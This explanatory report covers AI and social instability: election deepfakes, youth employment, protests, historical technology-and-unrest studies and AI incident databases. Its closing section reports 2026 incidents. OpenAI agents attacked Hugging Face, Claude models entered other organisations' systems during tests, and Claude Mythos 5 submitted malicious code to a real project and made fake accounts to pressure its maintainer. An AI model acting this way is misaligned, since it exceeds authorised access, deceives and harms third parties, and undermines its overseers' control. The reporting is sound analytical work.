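The flood of convincing AI fakes that many people expected in the 2024 elections mostly did not happen. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* recounts how American institutions prepared for it, with sixteen states passing laws on AI in campaigns. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Some of the 78 weren't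 meant to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to speak to voters.

Several things could explain why AI fakes caused little disruption in the 2024 elections. The new laws and the AI companies' safeguards may have worked, the fakes may have been too crude, or campaigns may have feared embarrassment. The explanation matters for forecasting because the last two restraints weaken as fakes improve and campaigns become less embarrassed to use them. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, suggests that public discussion was skewed from the start, partly because companies, academics and other experts gain from making strong claims about AI.

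Spending on AI-made political ads was far higher in the American midterms of November 2026 than in the 2024 campaign. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or altered with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported 220 ads and more than $137 million by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that final spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of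 the ads.

Some of the ads were deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, released six more AI-made ads mocking Talarico within several days, according to PolitiFact. More than 70% of the ads in the October count had no notice that they used AI.

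These totals do not measure deception accurately, however. They miss some deceptive ads because the researchers find ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. They also include ads that are not deceptive, such as one that uses AI to replace stock footage of a handshake. The totals may also rise because journalists take more interest in the subject and report more cases.

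The spending also does not measure how much more persuasive AI made the ads. The $187 million paid for promoting them, and without AI most of it would probably have paid for other attack ads. AI's effect is therefore the difference in persuasiveness between an AI-made attack ad and the ordinary one voters would have seen instead, and nobody has good evidence of how large that difference was.

Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the campaign, won his race, according to Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans, who bought most of the AI-made ads, lost both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These results make it unlikely that the ads could overcome a strong national swing, but they don't show that the ads had no effect. A candidate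 who lost by four points might have lost by four and a half without the ads, and a half-point effect would decide a close race.

### Trust and election information

Fakes might damage trust even if they change no votes. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to believe nothing. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nate Persily argued that AI is worsening an existing loss of faith in elite institutions. Both describe something close to the liar's dividend, but neither offered a measurement. The slight net gain in trust that Pew found among the Americans it questioned twice is only weak evidence against the worry. The second survey came before the AI-made ads of 2026, and the question was about trust in other people.

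The closest thing to a test is an experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Researchers added notices about the use of AI to several videos, some real and some fake. Voters then trusted the videos less and were less receptive to their messages. Notices could weaken a fake attack, but most of the ads in 2026 had none. The result also suggests that somebody could discredit genuine footage by attaching a false notice to it. The experiment tested reactions to particular videos and didn't measure whether people lost trust in elections or in politicians generally.

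Foreign operations are harder to count because the public learns only about those that get caught. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of the material before OpenAI stopped the effort. The number of stories doesn't show how many people read them, which could be anywhere from almost none to millions.

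Between February and August 2026, Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also tested whether chatbots help or harm voters trying to check a claim. Popular chatbots consistently disputed false claims, such as those of mass voter fraud. But most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the content themselves.

The experiments on political persuasion did not show how many voters would ever discuss an election with a chatbot, but a survey by the consultants' foundation gives a rough idea. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Far fewer people will have argued with a chatbot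 instructed to persuade them, as participants in the experiments did for nine minutes, than will have used AI to look up a candidate. Still, campaigns now think AI answers matter enough to try to influence them. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them, and a conservative group has studied which sources the models cite.

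### Young workers and the missing shock

If AI were destabilising societies by destroying jobs, employment data should show it early. Four results from 2026 seem to conflict. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, 2026) found a large employment gap among young Americans in jobs where AI could do many of the tasks. Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found a change in hiring but not in total employment. Statistics Canada found little effect of any kind, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reported that overall American unemployment was low.

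| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people, and total headcount | Hiring has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring | No broad evidence that AI had cut it substantially; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |
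| US jobs report, November 2026 | Unemployment and payrolls | Unemployment at 4.0%; payrolls down by 6,000 |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the four measure different things. A firm with 1,000 employees, for example, might lose 100 each year and replace them with 100 recruits, 60 of them young. If jobs elsewhere become scarce and only 80 people leave, the firm might hire 20 fewer young people. Its headcount is still 1,000 and nobody has lost a job, but it has cut its hiring of young people by a third. The national unemployment rate would barely change, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and those who settle for a worse job still count as employed.

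AI plays no part in that example, which is why it matters to compare exposed jobs with unexposed ones. If youth hiring fell by 12% in exposed jobs and 10% in the others, AI could account for at most about two percentage points of the fall, unless it also affected the supposedly unexposed jobs. The Canadian result suggests that much of the fall there had a wider cause. The French and American results show a difference between exposed jobs and others, but something other than AI could have affected the same occupations. For example, interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before the French decline began, and technology companies that had expanded on cheap borrowing had reason to stop recruiting. Exposure also measures what AI could do in a job, but some employers in exposed occupations may hardly use it.

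Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly one worker in 800 over three and a half years. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI to avoid admitting to poor sales. It also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. That is more than the number of layoffs, but someone laid off from a job such as copywriting can't easily become an electrician.

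With unemployment at 4.0%, the United States is far from the shocks described in the more dramatic theories. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation eliminates nearly 40% of jobs, and Carvalho expects displaced workers to find no better work to move up to. The data fit the theory of blocked careers better, because it requires only a growing number of educated young people who can't find the work they trained for. A 19% gap would be large enough to matter if it lasted and the people affected found no comparable work. But the employment figures don't show whether these people are angry, whom they blame, or whether anyone is organising them.

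The figures on pay are more troubling, because they are consistent with the theory that workers lose bargaining power gradually. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues had proposed tracking labour's share to detect this loss of power, though the figure of about 60% that they cite uses a broader definition. Their theory predicts a falling share, but the share could also fall because profits rose in an investment boom while people's work remained just as necessary. It would take a longer decline, concentrated in industries that had automated, to favour their theory over this explanation.

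### Protests, violence and votes

The evidence on unrest is much weaker than the evidence on jobs. Reporters have described individual protests, mostly against data centres. People demonstrated against one at the Utah state Capitol on 23 May 2026, the radio station WYSU (2026) reported, and residents of Sugarloaf Township, a rural community in Pennsylvania, also protested. Such reports show that AI can lead people to protest, but not whether protests are becoming more frequent, because editors cover more of them when the subject is in the news. There is also no good evidence on whether sabotage or violence against AI companies is increasing.

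The data-centre protests also don't fit the theories very well. The theories mostly concern people who have lost work or status, whereas these protesters object to a building near their homes and its demands on land and electricity. In Sugarloaf Township, the protesters called the issue nonpartisan, and Rogelberg quotes one who found it invigorating to meet neighbours with different views on other subjects. Having a shared opponent may have made neighbours less hostile to each other's politics. A demonstration at a state capitol is also a peaceful way to pursue a dispute, so a rise in such protests might show that a society is handling its conflicts over AI reasonably well.

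Threats are closer to what the theories predict. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center linked threats of violence against election officials partly to conspiracy theories that AI supports (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). That is plausible, but he gave no figures for AI's share, and people were threatening election officials before chatbots became common. According to Kleinfeld's figures, threats against local officials in general fell to a record low in 2026, while AI-made political material multiplied. Without AI, threats might have fallen further.

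The theories depend most on the claim that people whose jobs AI threatens will vote differently, trust the government less or become less attached to democracy. There is no good evidence on whether they do. Comparing exposed workers with others won't settle it, because exposed jobs involve mental work and many of the people who do them are graduates living in cities, who already differ from other voters. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years, from before their employers adopted AI, and compare them with similar people whose employers adopted it later. They would also have to separate the effect of losing work from the effect of reading that everyone soon will, which could influence even people whose own jobs are safe.

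In the midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on discontent over AI, including job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The industry also tried to influence the outcome. By July, AI-focused super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) had put $43.3 million into congressional races, WYSU reported. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their wealth this way to block resistance. In 2026, however, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those in favour of AI safety did well, according to Transformer. This looks like the counteracting feedback that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out. But it is only one election,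 and the safety groups may just have been better at picking candidates who were going to win. Transformer also judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

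## Historical cases of new technology and unrest

Chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years, so nobody can yet observe their effects on a society over a generation. Researchers can do this for older machines and media, and many of them compare places that a technology reached early with places it reached later. If a hill blocks a radio signal from one village but not from its neighbour, which of the two gets the signal is almost random.

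Most technologies don't spread so conveniently. Farmers buy machines where they expect a profit and perhaps avoid them where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without a machine mixes its effects with the reasons for buying it. One solution is to find what economists call an instrument, something that influenced where people adopted the technology but had no other connection with unrest.

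### Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830

In August 1830, riots broke out among farm workers in Kent. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. These "Captain Swing" riots were the largest wave of unrest in English history. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a worker with a horse-powered threshing machine could do the work of five.

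In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) mapped the machines using farm surveys and newspaper advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. This difference could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they feared riots, or overstate it if some other factor made both machines and riots more likely.

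Caprettini and Voth used soil as their instrument. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils because British clay was hard to work. On the trend they fitted to 9,674 parishes, 100 parishes without heavy soil had about 8 recorded machines and 41 riots, while 100 with only heavy soil had about 4 machines and 21 riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, about four extra machines led to about 20 extra riots, or between five and six riots per machine. Adjusting for population and other differences raises the estimate to about 6.5.

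This conclusion depends on the parishes not differing in other ways that affected unrest. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with different soils had similar population densities, occupations and spending on poor relief, and similar amounts of unrest before 1830. These checks make another long-standing difference unlikely, but they don't rule out something peculiar to 1830, such as that year's poor harvest, which may have hurt wheat-growing parishes most.

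The size of the effect is also much less certain than its direction. There were 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots per parish, so at 6.5 riots per machine, the machines would have caused

0.062 × 6.5 ≈ 0.40 riots per parish,

which is more than the number that took place. The lower end of the margin of error, about 3.2 riots per machine, would still blame machines for nearly two-thirds of the riots. The simple comparison without the soil data gives only about 0.35 riots per machine, or 7% of the total, but it is probably too low because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had appeared in the advertisements.

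The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, as in remote ones. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard these results as suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

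The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth also cite Aidt and Franck, who credit the riots with helping to bring about institutional reform, which fits the theory that elites concede when they fear revolt. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article doesn't repeat this finding. If this finding is right, the rioters achieved some of what they wanted, but later growth suffered.

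### Industrial robots and the radical right

Workers in modern democracies can oppose a change by voting, without destroying property. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They wanted to compare individuals as well as regions, because automation benefits some people and harms others in the same town.

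A person's current job is a poor guide to whether robots have harmed her. A former welder who now works in a café would count as unexposed, although robots may have displaced her from welding. The team therefore estimated which jobs someone like her would probably have held before automation, then combined that estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast her country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the team accounted for hostility to immigrants, worries about status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

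In an earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), the same researchers used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, since one country's politics are unlikely to determine how many robots other countries buy. People exposed to robot adoption had a worse view of their economic situation, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. Falling satisfaction with democracy is closer to social instability than a vote for an unconventional party, which is a peaceful way to object.

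In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, the researchers stress that robots are one cause among several. Stanig suspects the discontent benefited the right partly because trade unions had declined. If so, the same job losses might have had different political results forty years earlier. Colantone is more hopeful about robots than about foreign competition, which ruined whole industrial districts. He told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so they make money that governments could redistribute.

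Robots mostly replaced manual workers, whereas AI threatens the jobs of many graduates. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* finds that graduates who feel vulnerable to technology have different party preferences from other graduates, and it adds to the evidence that technological change increases support for right-wing populists. But it measures how vulnerable people feel, and general pessimism could explain both that feeling and their party preferences.

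### German radio before and after 1933

The most direct evidence that a medium's effect depends on who controls it comes from Germany. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without access to radio. While the democratic Weimar government controlled political news, the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly where people could receive radio broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations broadcast for the Nazis, and the effect reversed before the last competitive election that March. An earlier version of the study, by Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, found that one month of Nazi control had completely undone the protection radio had given since 1930.

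Radio later helped the Nazis enrol party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in towns where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and backfired where it had been weak. A national average would have hidden these opposite effects.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM, founded by members of the extremist movement, called Tutsis cockroaches and told listeners that nobody would be punished for killing them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how many people the station drew into the violence. Hills blocked the signal in some places, so the study compared how much of each village could receive it with the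 number of villagers later prosecuted.

Participation was 12% to 13% higher for each standard deviation of extra coverage. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station. For the organised militias, he estimates that coverage in neighbouring villages added 16,000 members and coverage in the militias' own villages added 6,000. This fits Granovetter's threshold model and interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who listened to the radio and then recruited others in person. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect, so the result doesn't simply reflect some other advantage of villages with good reception.

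The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that people were killed nationwide even though RTLM's signal probably didn't cover the whole country, and that violence began earliest in some of the most mountainous regions, where reception should have been poor. The international tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed only about ten cases in which attacks followed a broadcast naming a person or place. Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" impact, mainly by coordinating leaders and showing that violence had official approval.

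*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) challenges the estimate more directly. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, argues that reception is a poor measure of listening. About a third of Rwandan households owned a radio, although only a fifth of the population had reception at home by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. People probably listened in bars, at neighbours' houses and in hillside fields. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell everyone the news. Danning also found that removing radio coverage from the statistical model made it no worse at predicting participation in villages not used to fit it. Nyseth Brehm found no significant link when she analysed the data by commune, which is much larger than a village.

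These criticisms cast more doubt on the figure of 51,000 than on the existence of an effect. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make a real effect look smaller, and they wouldn't explain why participation rose with coverage. A cause responsible for a tenth of the violence might also do little to help predict what happened in any one village. Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to, since a tenth of the perpetrators is a minority but still tens of thousands of people.

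### Facebook and attacks on refugees

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and a charity recorded 3,335 incidents against them between January 2015 and early 2017, including arson and assault. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and estimated how many people in each municipality used the page. When such posts became more common nationally, attacks rose more in municipalities where the page had more users. Bochum and Hannover differed by about one standard deviation in their use of the page. The predicted rise in attacks between a week with few posts about refugees and a week with many was larger in the city with more users, by 35% of the national average rate.

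Places with many AfD users might have reacted more strongly to the news even without Facebook, so Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when people lost access. During severe local internet outages, attacks were 70% below average and the link with posts disappeared. That result rests on very few attacks, however. The study includes 313 such outages, each in one municipality for one week, and at the average rate of one attack per 150 municipality-weeks, only about two attacks would be expected during all of them. The eight large Facebook outages provide better evidence because they affected the whole country, which averaged 30 attacks a week. The extra risk in places with many AfD users disappeared during those outages too.

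Müller and Schwarz claim that Facebook helps existing hatred spread, not that it creates hatred "out of thin air". In a separate study of Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crimes, they found that one standard deviation more Twitter use was associated with 32% more hate crimes. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, a later reanalysis by Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues, confirmed that study's main result. This is reassuring about the researchers' work, but it doesn't test their result on Facebook in Germany.

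Germany responded with a law that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) estimates that the law reduced attacks on refugees by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to the AfD's page. A separate comparison with other countries suggests that it prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve, so the law seems to have worked partly by making attacks harder to organise. The fines took effect only in January 2018, more than two years after the refugees began arriving in large numbers.

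### Grievances, control and institutions

In each case, the technology aggravated an existing conflict. Enclosure had already impoverished English labourers, Rwanda had been at war since 1990, and Nazi broadcasts backfired among people who didn't share their antisemitism. The same AI system might therefore do little harm in one country and serious harm in another, and testing it in a calm country would poorly predict its effects in a divided one.

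The deadliest cases, Nazi radio and RTLM, were also cases of misuse, in which people deliberately used the medium to promote violence. The threshing machines are the clearest case of structural harm, because farmers bought them to save money and nobody intended to cause a riot. Robots are similar. Facebook falls in between, since users posted the hatred but the company mainly wanted their attention. These cases give more support to the fear that structural harm creates conditions malicious people can exploit than to the fear that structural harm alone could be as bad as the worst accidents.

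Institutions limited the damage when they were independent of the people causing it. The British state combined repression with reform, and the German parliament could regulate a company it didn't own. In Rwanda the government was directing the killing, which ended only when a rebel army defeated it. German radio changed sides quickly, and the same could happen in any country whose citizens get their news from a few AI systems, because whoever took over those systems would also take over their audience. Such a takeover would be harder in a country with many competing systems.

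### What the past can say about AI

Researchers chose these cases because they suspected harm, and technologies that seem harmless are rarely studied for their effect on unrest. A fairer sample of communication technologies gives mixed results. Danning's review includes studies in which mobile phone coverage was associated with more collective violence in Africa but fewer attacks in Iraq, and one in which West German television had no detectable link with protests in East Germany. Even in the English case, about three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. Caprettini and Voth write that unrest caused by technological unemployment has so far been "a rare event", but that this is not inevitable.

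Threshing was unusual because it was the main source of income for a large part of the workforce for many months of the year, the machines spread fast, and they created work for horses, women and boys rather than skilled jobs. Later technologies, such as those that replaced telephone operators, affected fewer people more slowly and often increased the demand for skilled workers. AI could resemble threshing more closely if it spread quickly and displaced skilled workers without creating comparable jobs. If it affected most kinds of work at once, it might also remove the option of moving to other work, which seems to have prevented unrest near manufacturing towns. However, the people AI displaces may be scattered across many cities and occupations, which would make them harder to organise than labourers in one village who all lost the same winter's work.

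The fact that earlier technologies didn't permanently ruin humanity's prospects is only partly reassuring. If 20 technologies had been as important as AI and each had a 14% chance of causing such a disaster, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. A clean record over 20 cases is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 50% per technology but weak evidence against a risk of 5%, even if AI belongs in the same group. If AI can replace people in ways that no earlier machine could, the record is even weaker evidence about its risk.

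History is a better guide to how long the damage lasts. The Swing riots were over by 1832, the Nazi regime lasted twelve years, and the Rwandan genocide ended in July 1994. The deaths were permanent, but most of the violence was brief because somebody defeated the people responsible or changed the conditions that had produced it. Prejudice can last much longer. Müller and Schwarz cite a study by Voigtländer and Voth, who found that German towns that had murdered their Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century were more likely to attack them again in the 1920s. Modern technology did not cause that hatred, which lasted almost six centuries, but radio was most effective in the places where the hatred had survived.

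## Records of AI accidents, and why they miss gradual harm

When an AI agent deletes a company's database, the company knows within minutes, whereas historians needed nearly two centuries to estimate how many riots the threshing machines caused. Several organisations keep lists of AI incidents, and in 2026 AI companies and government testers also published detailed investigations of accidents involving the most capable models. These records provide most of the direct evidence on accident risk.

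### What the databases collect

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and experts. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and several reports can describe the same incident. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and by the end of July its incident numbers had reached 1,618. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) explains that the numbering system imitates a catalogue of software vulnerabilities and the American database of aviation accidents. Both list separate faults or events that people can investigate one at a time.

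The OECD's monitor is much larger because software gathers its entries from news around the world. It held about 17,600 entries in September 2026, but many of these are hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. For example, the OECD lists a contract to use AI to detect mines as a hazard because the system might malfunction. One of the newest entries in September was a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI.

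These totals count different things. The AI Incident Database's 5,000 are reports, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's 1,700 are kinds of risk that researchers have described. The website Globaia gives both figures alongside more than 14,000 for the OECD monitor, as if all three counted real incidents.

Most of the recent entries in the AI Incident Database are not accidents. TechRound reported that 179 of the 346 incidents the database logged for 2025 involved deepfakes. A deepfake scam is misuse, because somebody intends the harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the same incidents by cause, shows that the share of deliberate ones has grown every year since 2021. The share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen over the same period. A language model assigns these labels from the submitted reports, so some of them will be wrong.

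The number of malfunctions can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If malfunctions rise from 40 a year to 60 while scams rise from 60 to 240, malfunctions fall from 40% of the total to 20%.

Records of AI accidents include little economic harm. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 and put only five of them under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, a category that covers disputes over layoffs, software that scores job applicants, and algorithms that set rents. By comparison, Fortune reported that American companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023.

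### How reporting shapes the counts

Reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October, according to Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 additions to the AI Incident Database between November 2025 and January 2026, compared with 148 between May and July. But one of the 108 dated from 2020, and Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the totals for past years keep changing.

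More accidents would raise these counts, but so would more press attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI agents, points out that public interest in AI increases reporting while use of AI is also growing, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Later, as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering incidents they would once have reported. The OECD finds that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall even when incidents become more common. For example, if coverage of AI doubles while incidents and coverage of them rise by half, the share falls by a quarter.

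Incident databases also reflect uneven attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases miss unreported cases and contain too many incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. Editors of the AI Incident Database say they add many deepfake scams partly because these scams get heavy news coverage.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. The deletion at PocketOS passed all six easily. The company's founder saw at once that the data had gone, knew which agent had deleted it, and was willing to discuss it publicly.

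Suppose a woman refuses to apologise to her sister because a chatbot told her she was in the right. The sister is hurt but doesn't know about the chatbot, and the woman thinks it gave her good advice, so neither of them would report it to a newspaper.

Differences at each filter compound. If each of the six filters lets through 90% of accidents, about 53% reach the database. If each lets through 60% of the cases of some gradual harm, only about 5% do. The gradual harm would then have to be about eleven times as common as accidents to appear in the database equally often.

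### Harm without a date, a system or a victim

Unlike most accidents, gradual harm often has no date, no system that failed and no victim who can complain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, says that growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. It concludes that its counts probably understate these harms.

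Air pollution shows how much harm a register of individual cases can miss. In 2020 a London coroner ruled that it had contributed to the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old girl, the first such ruling in Britain. A register would have contained that one death. Public Health England had estimated that long-term exposure caused the equivalent of 28,000 to 36,000 deaths a year, using studies that compared death rates among people who breathed cleaner and dirtier air. Only a comparison of this kind can show whether an empty register means that there is no harm or that the harm has gone unrecorded.

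Even a well-documented event may have effects that nobody can measure. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about other subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. The episode is easy to log because it has a date, a system and a responsible company. But nobody can tell from a log entry how many users believed the claims, or how many came to trust chatbots, the news or each other less.

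A survey probably couldn't show it either. Suppose that one American adult in 50 saw the replies and that one in ten of them stopped believing that most people can be trusted. The national figure would fall by 0.2 percentage points, from 34% to 33.8%, or about half a million people. Pollsters would need to question nearly 900,000 people before the episode and as many again afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They would still not know whether Grok or something else that month had caused it.

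Grok's insertions also became known because they were clumsy. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could get its chatbot to emphasise some sources and arguments over others. If it did this well, users wouldn't notice, so there would be no incident to record in the databases. In their experiment, such subtle persuasion had little effect on opinions about one issue, so the harm missing from the databases may be small, though researchers can't confirm that from the databases alone.

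### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand, according to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Members of Congress demanded urgent action to investigate the attack and prevent another.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the company discovered only in August. In all four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts,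 had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The January incident shows that databases can miss accidents too, since Anthropic had the transcript for months before anyone recognised what it contained.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own testing the previous month. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty".

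The known harm from these incidents is modest. The institute says the attack on the software project caused no harm. Anthropic notified the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and there are no reports that anybody was hurt. An ordinary coding agent may have done more harm to PocketOS's customers, who lost reservations.

A small harm can still reveal a serious fault. Großmann argues that outcomes alone can't establish misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Replaying the test gave better evidence, as the institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Yet when the testers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. A belief that nobody real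 would be affected therefore can't alone explain the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has given different accounts of the cause. It told Congress in a letter that the faulty setup explained its incidents better than "misaligned goals" did, but later backed away from this claim, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On either account these were accidents, since the people running the tests could have prevented them.

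OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

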